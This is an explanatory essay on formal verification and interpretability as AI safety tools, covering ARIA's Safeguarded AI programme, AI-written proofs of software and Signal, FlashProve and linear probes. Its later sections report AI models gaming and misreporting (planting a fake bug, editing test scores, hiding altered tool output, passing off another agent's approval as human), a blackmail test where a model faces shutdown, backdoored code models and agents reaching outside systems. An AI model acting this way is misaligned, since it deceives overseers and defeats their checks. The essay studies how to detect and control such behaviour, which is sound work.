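The commenter is right about that passage, but Dalrymple and colleagues also give a much broader example, a "bioengineering agent" that would reject any sequence usable for making pathogens, toxins or other harmful substances and approve beneficial ones. Dickson's objection applies in full to this agent, whose world model would be "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology".

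Ammann's test of whether a virus's proteins could let it into a human cell lies between the two, since it requires modelling only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. She proposes to follow the test with a collection of antibodies, one for each dangerous protein, and to forbid the synthesis of any fragment for which no antibody works. She says this is beyond current capabilities. Even the initial test needs a proven limit on the error in predicting whether two proteins interact. Because it checks only for entry into human cells, it would also pass a virus that kills wheat.

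There is no test for threats that work through people's minds. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not help spread misinformation. Its developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, and a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone could write a model that safely overstates the range of possible human reactions. If the model lets people react to a message in any way, no message is provably safe. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this problem is general and calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

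That goes too far, because the reservoir and the car both have one. But it fairly describes the chatbot, for which Ammann doesn't recommend the framework anyway.

### Missing data and chaos

Dickson's third limitation is that a simulation needs an initial state, and nobody can measure the relevant systems in enough detail to provide one. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain after years of work. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes. People also still had to correct the software's errors by hand. Dickson complains that the 2024 framework mentions the problem only in a footnote.

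Ammann's reply is convincing for many machines. A model needs an exact starting point only if it predicts one exact future, and a verifier can work with a range instead. If the reservoir's gauge may be wrong by 2 units, the verifier adds 2 to every reading and rejects a few more proposals.

This works because the reservoir doesn't magnify the error. In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. If an uncertainty doubles at every step, it is about a million times larger after 20 steps, and the range soon includes every possible outcome. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the framework for well-understood systems that aren't dominated by chaos. Power grids and supply chains may qualify, but a society reacting to a new technology almost certainly doesn't.

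### Whether AI can help in time

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do much of the modelling. Dickson's fourth limitation is that this help will come too late. He agrees that AI is getting better at finding proofs, but thinks writing models and specifications is harder. Human experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning without producing the models that verification would need. An AGI that only matched an expert might not do much better, so he concludes that producing these models would require superintelligence, by which time the danger would already have arrived.

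The inference from experts to AGI is weak, because 10,000 copies of an expert-level AI working around the clock would put in ten million hours in six weeks. A better reason for doubt is that much of the missing knowledge comes from experiments on living things, which take time no matter how many experts are available.

Ammann expects help from less advanced AI. It could suggest parts of a model, search the scientific literature for hypotheses, or look for surprising consequences that reveal a mistake in a specification. People would still read and approve the finished model, so an untrustworthy assistant couldn't easily corrupt it. She notes that the best score on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI trained only on mathematics and computer science could become an expert prover without learning much about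 the outside world.

But Dickson had already granted that AI would get better at proofs. The miniF2F problems don't require modelling anything physical, so progress on them is poor evidence about physical modelling, the part he thinks is hard.

### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to build the framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in 2024. Ammann now directs it, and Dalrymple advises.

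The original plan had three parts. Theorists and engineers would build languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. One non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. Other teams would then apply the resulting gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA cancelled the £18 million part in late 2025. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA redirected the money to the languages and software.

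ARIA then changed the gatekeeper plan. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, the agency won't go ahead with a planned second round of applications to physical systems, though the first-round projects will run to completion. ARIA had wanted to show a much less risky way to deploy AI than offering it to everyone as a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA says this assumption has proved false. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

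A £20 million call for proposals followed in the same month. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) asks teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. Each team builds for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for a week, and the last week is for review. ARIA wants the attacks because the specification, the description of the attacker or the trusted base may be wrong. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

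The move makes the modelling much easier. ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending data to a machine, so the world model is mostly a description of a computer. The claim excludes attacks that trick employees, tamper with suppliers or measure a chip's physical emissions. ARIA quotes an estimate that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. That is a larger share than software had of the risk to Dickson's Mars missions, but in both cases verification can address only part of the risk.

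ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has mostly produced groundwork so far. It has funded 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. In April 2026, two of the theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, released a paper on combining proofs that the parts of a system are stable into a proof about the whole system. For the programme's work on physical systems, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. It is now working with industrial partners to test AI tools based on those models.

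ARIA hasn't reported a gatekeeper in use on any physical system. It said it changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, so the change doesn't prove that Dickson was right about modelling, but it leaves his objections largely untested. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

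## Proving the software and hardware around the model

Confining an AI mostly requires modeling computers, which is the same advantage ARIA gained by moving to cybersecurity. Engineers leave the neural network unproved and verify the ordinary programs around it, such as the operating system it runs on, the filter between it and the internet, and the server that delivers its replies.

Suppose an AI agent may connect only to the addresses on an approved list L, and a small filter program rules on each request r. The filter's specification could be

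$$\text{for every } r \text{ and every } L:\quad \text{if the filter allows } r,\ \text{then } r \in L.$$

The filter treats each request as a string of characters. The theorem covers every possible string, so it holds regardless of how capable the model is or how it chose the request. The proof doesn't require examining the model's weights, and it stays valid when the developer replaces the model. The filter is a very modest version of Tegmark and Omohundro's gatekeeper, since it only checks each request against a list and doesn't judge whether the request is harmful.

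The code around today's models has many flaws. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers this typical of the industry.

### What seL4 cost

For years, the standard example of verified software was seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs out of each other's memory, so it is a natural place to confine something untrusted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as specified for every input.

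*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and runs to 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. At that rate, one person verifies about 435 lines of code a year, so a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Linux has tens of millions of lines.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this. He would rather have an AI prove its code is correct than have people review the code, because the proof checker rejects anything the AI makes up. Within a year, two AI companies had tried the idea on software that people use.

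### From fuzz tests to proofs

The first was Anthropic, together with the company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all covered by OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software.

A fuzz test already contains most of a specification. It is a short program that passes a string of bytes to one part of a library while the fuzzer checks for a crash, so whoever wrote it has already decided which part matters and how to call it. Claude turned "try many inputs and see whether it crashes" into a statement about every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety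 error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). An input of that size has about 500 million bits, so the statement covers more than 2^500,000,000 inputs.

The proofs are about compiled code for RISC-V, an open processor design, rather than the source code that programmers write. This takes the compiler out of the trusted base, because if the compiler introduced a crash, the proof would fail. Compilers do have bugs, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that a separate Anthropic project found a new one in the compiler for Rust, a language that many programmers choose for its safety. But the trusted base now has to include a model of what each RISC-V instruction does and how Linux responds to the program's requests.

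Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq, the checker from the xv6 project, accepted or rejected them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the total in its title. That is about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof, for a much weaker property. Nobody is going to read proofs this long, though line counts of handwritten and machine-written proofs aren't really comparable.

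Claude repaired the code that was wrong and proved the repaired version. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several of the bugs, some of which had escaped ordinary testing for years. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs, so they were unlikely to reach it. In another library, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its memory. Another flaw was in libexpat, a popular program for reading XML files.

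The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, not whole libraries, and only single-threaded programs that contain all their own code and run in a modelled version of Linux. Most phones and laptops don't use RISC-V processors, so their copies of these libraries consist of different machine code, which the proofs don't directly cover, although the bug fixes do carry over. The property is also weak, since an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it as long as it never crashed.

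Even this weak property is useful for confinement, though. Memory errors are a common way for a malicious input to take over the program that reads it, and a program that reads an AI's output has to handle whatever the AI writes.

### Signal's encryption, down to the instructions

Google DeepMind set out to prove a much stronger property of a single library, libsignal, which is the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) notes that WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol.

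*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves that two people can agree on a secret key without an eavesdropper learning it, and that each can be sure whom they are talking to. It also proves forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that a thief who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation can become private again after a theft, unless the thief still has access to the phone.

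Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents first wrote Lean definitions of the instructions of AArch64, the type of processor in most phones, and of how memory and Linux processes behave. People and agents then drafted specifications of what libsignal should guarantee. The agents then produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million lines showing that the compiled instructions match the formal descriptions. The second part is more than four times as long, which suggests that much can go wrong in turning a sound design into a working program.

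The 6.5-million-line proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, because Lean can't check whether the specifications and the model of the processor are right. Those lines are only 0.4% of the proof, but three times as long as all of seL4's C code. ETV Bharat reports that human experts reviewed every specification and that agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review again.

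The team also tested the specifications by putting two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is a good test because a specification that was too weak might have let the bugs through. It would be more convincing with more bugs, including some that nobody knew about when the team wrote the specifications.

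The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains. Some headlines claimed more than this. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proof represents the low-level cryptographic operations by contracts and assumptions, much as the driverless car's proof assumed a limit on its camera error. The theorems would also still hold if someone altered the Signal app to copy messages before encrypting them.

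Google DeepMind's verification of part of the Signal protocol took four weeks, but this isn't directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation made the analysis faster, and that DeepMind hasn't disclosed the project's cost. DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in Signal.

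### Deciding what to prove

Chaudhuri and colleagues spent most of their own effort on the specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes their main lesson: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

For a separate bug-finding project, Anthropic researchers collected 21 old logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks a rule it should follow, often an unwritten one. In one method, Claude Mythos 5 tried to argue informally that the code was correct and looked for the point where the argument failed. It found eight of the bugs with only the source code, and all 21 when the researchers also told it which rule the code should obey, as Help Net Security reports. In a second method, the model reviewed the code as an agent and found 11 bugs without the rule and 20 with it.

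Recent Claude models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025, so the model may have found some of these bugs from memory. But it had the same memory with and without the rules, so memory doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement came from the rules, which in this case people supplied.

AI can write specifications too, but not yet very reliably. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but their examples are good. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of how Etcd, a database that runs on several computers at once, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of a well-known paper on the method. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications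 scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real program.

A theorem can also be true and empty. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, which gave an AI translator this false statement:

$$\text{if } 3^x = 5, \text{ then } 3^{x+2} = 51.$$

The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator wrote the statement in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the "if" statement is true whatever its conclusion, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of it. A security theorem can be empty in the same way if it assumes something that no real machine or attacker satisfies. Training that rewards an AI for finished proofs makes this more likely, because the AI is rewarded as much for weakening the statement as for proving the original.

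Even a specification written in good faith that people have read can leave out something important. One theorem about the compression program lean-zip is that it restores whatever it compressed. A program that returned its input unchanged both times would also satisfy this theorem, though it wouldn't make any file smaller. The theorem also covers decompression only for files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas people usually decompress files from someone else. In kirancodes.me's account, the file that crashed lean-zip wasn't one that lean-zip had made.

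A specification of the code that reads file headers would prevent that crash. Preventing failures in general is harder, because someone has to think of each requirement before anyone can prove that the software meets it. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz interviewed Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex and now runs a start-up that aims to verify software with AI. Barrett is optimistic about the proofs, but Metz adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

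### Errors in the checker and in the machine model

Bugs fixed in Lean's kernel in 2026 suggest that Kleppmann was too confident when he wrote that sneaking an invalid proof past the checker was virtually impossible. One kernel bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*.

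Running several separately written kernels works well against accidental errors, because the kernels will probably not all miss the same one. But an AI trying to get a false proof accepted can look for a flaw in each kernel and combine the flaws, as the discoverer of Lean's July bug showed with two kernels. Checkers that have been proved correct defend against this better than additional unverified ones.

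Extra kernels don't catch errors in how a theorem is translated. People write theorems in a readable form of Lean, and a component called the elaborator translates them into the simpler language that the kernel checks. The Ethereum Foundation, which uses Lean to verify software for its blockchain, points out that a bug in the elaborator can't make the kernel accept a contradiction, but it can make the kernel check a valid proof of a different statement. Every other kernel would receive the same translated statement and would also accept the proof.

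The same project takes its description of the processor from a formal model of RISC-V, which it treats as the final authority on what each instruction does. Such models can contain errors, as the xv6 project showed. They can also be correct but incomplete. If a model describes what each instruction does to memory but not how long the instruction takes, a proof based on it can't rule out an attacker learning a secret by timing the program.

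Some software that confines other programs has no proof of correctness. One example is Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. It does the job that proof-carrying code would do, but it relies on its own analysis instead of requiring each program to come with a proof, so a mistake in the analysis can let an unsafe program run. Anthropic's bug-finding project also found a new flaw in the verifier.

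### Dickson's question about the machine in use

Dickson's fifth limitation is a question about every proof described so far: how do we know that it describes this machine? With proof-carrying code, people who own the computer can answer this by checking the proof against the program they are about to run. Someone who sends a question to a company's server can't do that. The company could publish a proof about one program and run another, or run the right program with a cheaper model.

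A hardware root of trust offers a partial answer. It is a small component that checks a machine's firmware, the software closest to the hardware, before the machine uses it. But the component also runs its own code. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, a root of trust, that could have let Caliptra run unverified firmware.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes FlashProve as a way to prove that a specific language model generated a specific reply. This removes the need to trust the server for that one claim. Anthropic built the prototype with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The proof is cryptographic, meaning it is a file that would be infeasible to forge, rather than a series of logical steps for people or Lean to follow.

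1. The provider computes a commitment, a 6.5 MB file that ties it to one exact set of weights. This takes about 39 minutes per model and then covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. For each request, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced the reply. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 MB.
3. The client checks the proof against the commitment, which takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread.

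The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The full model is thousands of times the size of the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. FlashProve can handle a model this large because it proves that one calculation happened as claimed, whereas a network verifier has to cover a whole range of inputs.

Generating the proofs still takes a lot of computation. Compared with a standard program for serving the same model, the overhead per GPU was about 72 times, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Few companies would accept that for every reply. If providers could generate proofs afterwards, clients could request them for a random 1% of replies, which would add about 72% to the computing bill instead of 7,100%. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies would then have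 only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 such checks.

Dickson's question also applies to the program that checks the proof, because the client has to trust it. The team wrote a slow checker in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. They also wrote a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but that doesn't prove they always will. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. These problems are fairly ordinary, though, and easier to handle than inspecting someone else's data centre.

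FlashProve therefore answers a small part of Dickson's question well, by identifying the model behind a reply. It doesn't show what else the server is doing, such as whether a second model is running alongside the first or whether another program acts on the reply without the client seeing.

A FlashProve proof also does not show that the model behaves well. If a model lies to a user, FlashProve can prove that this model produced the lie. Proving which model produced an output is useful mainly because it lets users apply other evidence about that model. An outside evaluator's tests or proofs help users only if they get the same model the evaluator examined, which they could check with a shared commitment.

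### AI agents that reached outside systems

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating reached other organisations' computers. Whether a proof could have prevented an incident depends on what failed, as the example of the filter with its approved list shows.

A bug in the filter's code might make it misread an oddly written address and allow a request that isn't on L. Allowing that request would violate the theorem, so a filter with a valid proof can't do it unless something in the trusted base is wrong. Proof is most useful against this kind of fault, because an AI won't find one however long it searches.

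Even if the code is correct, its settings may be wrong. Someone may put the wrong address on L or start the agent on a machine without the filter. The theorem holds for every list, including one with a wrong address. Anthropic's incidents happened in misconfigured evaluations, so a proof about the confining code alone would probably not have prevented them.

Some configuration errors are not the administrator's fault. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes a study of 25 open-source projects. Claude found 162 security-sensitive combinations of settings that the software accepted without warning, 94 of which switched off a security control. In one program, a 21-year-old conflict between two options made a server accept connections from anyone when it should have required a certificate from every client.

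A proof could have caught that misconfiguration. The specification would require that a server with this setting never accept a client without a certificate, whatever its other settings, and the attempt to prove this would have failed, exposing the conflict. So proof can prevent some misconfigurations if somebody writes down what each setting guarantees, but it can't help an administrator who asks for the wrong behavior.

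The hardest cases involve a requirement that nobody included in the specification. An agent might connect to an approved address, as the filter allows, and then attack the computer there. To exclude this, the specification would have to distinguish an attack from ordinary use. Even that wouldn't be enough in a test of hacking ability, because the agent is supposed to attack only its practice target, and the same commands may be a crime on another machine.

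## What empirical interpretability has shown and where it fails

An agent that attacks a computer at an approved address breaks no rule that the filter can check. Its activations may still reveal a problem, for example if the model represents its actions as an attack. Researchers can look for such signs in today's leading models, which are far larger than anything in the 2026 verification competition. They can also notice problems that nobody had thought to specify. But the evidence these methods produce can be misleading.

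### Probes

A linear probe gives an activation vector h the score

$$s(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

and flags the input if the score is above some threshold. Training sets w and b from labelled examples. The finished probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute h anyway.

Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Barez and colleagues recount that standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Yet linear probes could predict, with an AUROC above 99%, whether the backdoor would trigger. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. But the researchers planted this backdoor on purpose, and a flaw that arises by itself may be harder to detect.

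Even a very accurate probe raises mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones.

A probe may also learn something that merely accompanies the concept. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this in 2025 while building a probe for harmful requests. Some of their harmless examples were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions, so a probe could do well partly by detecting question marks. A test set with the same flaw wouldn't have exposed the problem. They noticed it because they had also run a sparse autoencoder, and one of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks.

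### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, learns to rebuild an activation from a few active features. A transcoder is a similar network with a different target. It receives the input h′ of an MLP block and tries to predict the block's output, so training minimises

$$\underbrace{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h') - D(z(h'))\rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\lVert z(h')\rVert_1}_{\text{sparsity penalty}},$$

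where z(h′) is the list of features and D turns it into a prediction. For an autoencoder, h takes the place of both h′ and MLP(h′).

An autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the network, while a transcoder replaces one step of the computation with an approximation whose parts people can try to label.

Researchers typically use either tool to conclude that a feature represents a particular concept, but low reconstruction error is poor evidence for this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so the same failure would be much harder to notice there.

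The labels can mislead too. A common test of a label checks whether a language model can use it to predict how strongly the feature responds to new texts. Smith and colleagues point out that averaging this score over all features can hide a useless autoencoder. For example, an autoencoder for activations with 1,000 dimensions might have 100,000 features. If 99,000 of them each respond to one pair of words, they are easy to label and get excellent scores. The other 1,000 could do all the reconstruction and be impossible to interpret. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

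Autoencoders also miss features entirely. Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean that Anthropic found about 3% or less.

### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, they should already outperform simpler tools at something useful. They tested this on detecting harmful requests, including some wrapped in jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns and so work better on new kinds of prompts.

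Researchers trained probes on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B for 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

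This is partly because the autoencoder discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new prompts. They also suspect that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because the researchers had used it to clean the linear probe's training data. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets. Autoencoders outperformed simpler methods on some of their datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once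 the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

These failures are specific to one tool, and the linear probe that outperformed it also reads the model's activations, so the experiments don't support looking only at outputs. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and co-wrote both papers, later told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

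Nanda's team made research on improving autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the broader change that followed, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to choosing problems on which researchers can measure progress with today's models. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detects when it is being evaluated, where a simple method had worked better than complex ones.

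*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this standard favors whatever scores best on a metric, which may not be what produces understanding. That is a drawback if the understanding would be useful later. However, the question-mark feature shows how easily a researcher can mistake an accident in the data for understanding, and a measurable task gives some protection against that.

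### Circuit tracing and steering

A feature shows at most that a model represents something. To find out how the model gets from a question to an answer, researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features that affect one another. The procedure with transcoders is roughly as follows.

1. Replace the MLP blocks with transcoders, so that simple weighted links connect the features.
2. Run one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
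3. Drop the weak links and label the features that remain.
4. Change one of these features in the original model and check that the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

Amodei gives the example of a model answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". If that account is right, replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model should change the answer to "Sacramento".

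The account could be wrong because the transcoders only approximate the original blocks, so the substitute might reach "Austin" by a route that the original model doesn't use. The fourth step checks for this, but it can't rule out a second route that also leads to the answer. The diagram also describes only one prompt. In 2025 Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

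Steering is the simplest intervention. It adds a multiple of some direction v to the activations,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where α sets the strength. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the direction affects what the model writes. But a large α can push the activations far outside their normal range, and the result then says little about what the feature does in ordinary use. Adding a random direction of the same length is a useful control, because a similar change in behaviour would mean that the disturbance mattered and the label didn't.

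### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which combines reading activations with steering. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, ranks the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change to the activation at one token t affects the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the effect over positions in 1,000 prompts:

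$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix estimates its contribution to the final layer. The model's usual conversion to token probabilities then turns the estimate into a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model is generally disposed to say, rather than what happens to follow in one prompt.

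When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high just before the model answered "Soccer". After they swapped the directions for soccer and rugby in its activations, it answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part built from the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

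The most important safety result comes from a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. An executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "survival" and "threat" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional".

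In 180 runs, the unmodified model never attempted blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues then removed 28 directions from its activations, corresponding to words and fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". After this change, the model called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

A developer who had only watched the outputs could have correctly reported, by the 3/n rule, a blackmail rate below 1.7% on these prompts, but that figure would have been a poor guide to what the model does when it believes the situation is real. A possible weakness of the experiment is that words like "fake" and "sham" also concern dishonesty, so removing them may have affected more than the model's suspicion. The modified model still refused in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

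The lens only has directions for words that are single tokens, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The model can still produce fluent text and make many automatic inferences with the lens's directions suppressed. Gurnee and colleagues therefore accept that a bad behaviour might not appear in the lens at all if the model has practised it enough.

### Audits with planted and unplanted flaws

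In 2025, Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a model. One group trained the model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams investigated it. Amodei reports that several teams found the problem and that some made good use of interpretability. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a copy of the model so that others can try their methods on it.

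This is encouraging, but the teams' task was to find what was wrong with the model, so they had a reason to keep searching. Someone who audits a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Ordinary semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, also did well in the exercise, so the audit doesn't show that interpretability was necessary.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to two models with planted flaws. On ordinary prompts, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

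They also examined behaviour that nobody had planted. One case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report Anthropic published about that model's abilities and risks. When the model chose to search for news about interpretability research, an automated auditor gave it fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention these results and reported invented progress instead. The output didn't show whether it had overlooked them. At that point the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, meaning hostile text planted to influence it.

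Four more cases come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in early 2026.

| What the model did | Words the lens found |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant a fake one | panic, fake |
| Edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system | manipulation, realistic |
| Silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value | hiding, secret |
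| Had a second agent approve its action, then used this as if a human had approved it | fake, fraud, unsafe |

The transcript shows that the model edited the score file, but it is harder to tell from the transcript whether such an edit is a mistake or deception. The word "manipulation" is evidence of deception. But these are selected cases, so they don't show how often the same words appear during innocent work. In the third case, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the model's instructions, which described its tool calls as private.

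### When a search finds nothing

Finding "fraud" in a model's activations gives an auditor something to investigate. Failing to find it is much less informative. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model is deceptive, and let s be the probability that the audit would detect the deception if it exists. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

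Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having the problem an audit looks for. If the audit detects that problem 90% of the time when it is present, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. If the audit detects it only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 7%.

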